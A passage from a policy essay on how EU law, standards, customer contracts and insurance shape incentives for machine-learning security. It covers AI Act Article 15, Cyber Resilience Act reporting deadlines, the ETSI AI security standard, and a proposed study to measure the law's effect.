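Article 15 of the AI Act is the only binding rule in the table that names attacks on ML. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to these "where appropriate". A company that sells résumé-screening software in the EU would therefore have to consider hidden text. The filter team and the assistant team probably would not have to comply, because filtering spam and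 drafting email are not among the listed uses.

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore paid for work that their competitors could put off. News of the change may also take time to spread. myctrl.tools' compliance guide, *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, lists the old date.

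Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their providers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider can keep selling new copies of an exempt system. This saves companies the expense of rebuilding old products, but may discourage them from redesigning a system to make it harder to attack, since that could end the exemption.

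The same regulation weakened a duty to educate staff. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. Lawmakers made this change to reduce the burden on smaller companies. The duty does not mention attacks, so a company might satisfy it with a course on writing better prompts.

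The assistant team's supplier may have legal duties even if the team doesn't. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement would begin.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software that contains a model, though it does not single out ML. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning after it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or mitigation. The reports go through a single website to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The website was running by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

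Manufacturers also have to tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. These disclosures could become a useful source of information about attacks on ML products. If someone used a hidden instruction to steal files through the assistant team's tool, the company would probably have to report it, although a purely online service may fall outside the Act. A company probably would not have to report a flaw like EchoLeak as exploited, because researchers found it and there was no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

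The reporting duty depends on what a manufacturer knows. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting deadline running, but that the Act does not require companies to search their older products for problems. A company that never monitors its model for attacks will have less to report than one that does, so a low number of reports in the first years will not show that attacks are rare.

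### Voluntary codes and standards

The British code is voluntary, but it has had influence abroad. In April 2025 the European standards body ETSI (2025) published a specification with 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions, followed in December by a full European standard, EN 304 223. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the British code and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies.

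Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks the standard addresses. The standard would therefore be more useful to the assistant team than Article 15 of the AI Act, which does not apply to them and does not name prompt injection. But the Estonian standards body EVS lists no related EU directive or regulation for the standard, which suggests that a company can't rely on the standard alone to prove that it complies with the Act.

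### What customers can demand

A customer can require more than the law does. For example, a bank that buys the assistant team's tool could require in the contract that the tool never sends mail without approval, and that the team tests it with hostile emails before each release. The sales staff would then have their own reason to keep the approval step, because they could lose the bank's business if it were removed.

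Few customers know enough to write contract terms on machine-learning security. Many instead send suppliers a standard security questionnaire about matters such as passwords and backups. If it doesn't cover prompt injection, a supplier can answer every question truthfully and still have a tool that is vulnerable to it. Certification saves work for both sides, since one audit can satisfy many customers. But an auditor may check only that the company has a procedure for managing risk, which reveals little about how easily someone could fool its model.

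Large public customers already make demands about ordinary security. Kumar and colleagues describe red teaming as a requirement for supplying software to US governments. The health technology news site HTN reports that NHS England, which runs England's health service, has sent its suppliers an open letter on cyber security and plans more direct contact with them.

Customers seem to ask about attacks on ML less often than about privacy. One engineer interviewed by Mink and colleagues had taken privacy courses because of big clients, but even the defence contractor's clients often did not ask for protection against attacks on their models. Some customers may assume the supplier has already dealt with the problem.

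### What insurers can demand

An insurer can ask similar questions before it sells a policy, and charge less if the answers are good. Whether this leads to better protection depends on whose losses the policy covers. In the earlier invented example, a measure costing $8,000 a year prevented $2,000 of expected losses to the company and $8,000 to outsiders. If the policy covers only the company's own losses, the measure saves the insurer $2,000 a year, so the insurer can't afford a discount large enough to pay for it. The company also has less reason to act once it is insured, because the insurer bears its losses.

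If the company is instead legally liable to the outsiders and the policy also covers their claims, the measure saves the insurer $10,000 a year. The insurer could then offer a $9,000 discount, which would leave it and the company each $1,000 better off. Insurance is therefore most likely to improve security when the law makes companies pay for the harm they cause to others.

Insurers can also exclude a type of loss, such as any loss caused by an AI system. A company that knows about the exclusion then has a stronger reason to prevent such losses, because it has to bear them itself. With so few attacks on record, insurers may find it easier to write a broad exclusion than to work out a fair discount for good defences.

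### The case for legal duties

The main argument for legal duties is that they can make a company take account of harm to other people. According to CRA Guide's *Penalties*, this is why the Cyber Resilience Act includes fines, as manufacturers had little incentive to spend money on security when users bore most of the damage.

In the insurance example, an uninsured company would pay for the measure only if it gained at least another $6,000 a year from it. The threat of a $300,000 fine would be enough if the regulator caught at least 2% of offenders each year (0.02 × $300,000 = $6,000), but it would have little effect if the regulator inspected very few companies. For a company with sales of €10 million, the maximum fine for breaking Article 15 is €300,000, because smaller companies face the lower of the two maximum fines.

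A law can also apply to companies whose customers never ask about security, and it protects careful companies from being undercut by competitors that neglect it. It may also spread knowledge, because a lawyer who reads Article 15 will have to ask the engineers what they have done about data poisoning, and some of the engineers may look it up for the first time.

However, a law can do this only if companies know about it. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security products, but the survey came from two open-source software organisations. The result suggests that many companies would miss a new legal duty, as they have missed news of the attacks.

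### The case against

Critics can object that the duties are too vague to follow. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions and hope to inform the standards that will fill in the details. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the article does not specify how much accuracy a provider should give up for robustness.

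The article also deals with accidental errors and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs, though a company often can't tell them apart, as with the self-driving vehicles that misread images. Because the wording is vague, lawmakers don't have to amend the law whenever researchers break a defence. But until the standards are ready, two honest companies could read the same sentence and do very different amounts of work.

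Another objection is that companies will produce documents instead of security. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns part of the article into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could truthfully answer "yes" even if the tests showed that its system was easy to fool. The worry is reasonable, given Microsoft's years of formal evaluations before Code Red and the finding that most security chiefs had an AI policy but most had not tested their AI systems.

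Compliance also takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If it costs every company $50,000, that is 5% of revenue for a firm with $1 million in sales and 0.005% for one with $1 billion. The EU has made several concessions for this reason. Small firms can use a simpler quality management system under the AI Act, and regulators can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act, as Prighter notes. These concessions are fair to small firms but leave a gap in protection, because a small firm's email assistant can expose as many private messages as a large firm's.

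Evidence from ordinary software suggests that orders can change practice when they set aside time for the work and someone checks the results. Microsoft's managers did both, and they counted flaws rather than completed forms. A regulator could similarly test a sample of products with real attacks. It could also concentrate on the makers of widely used libraries, since changing one default did more to spread safetensors than thousands of separate requests to model owners.

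### How to measure the effect of a law

Nobody can yet have measured how Article 15 affects ML security, because no company has to comply with it until December 2027. Its two starting dates will give researchers a good opportunity to measure this, because new recruitment software will have to comply eight months before new AI in medical devices does.

Researchers could test recruitment and medical products launched during 2027 and compare them with those launched in the first half of 2028. They would need new products each time, because older ones are exempt. They would also need the owners' permission and would run the same types of attack on every product. Suppose the attacks succeed against 60% of both kinds of product launched in 2027, but against 40% of the recruitment products and 55% of the medical products launched in 2028. The estimated effect of the law would be a reduction of (60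 − 40) − (60 − 55) = 15 percentage points.

With 200 products in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so even an effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers would probably need regulators' help to find 800 suitable products. They should also collect each provider's compliance documents. If the documents improved but attacks succeeded as often as before, the critics would be right that compliance was box-ticking.

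The comparison could still understate the law's effect, because some providers of recruitment software will prepare early. It could also overstate the effect, because others may rush weak products onto the market before December 2027 to gain the exemption.
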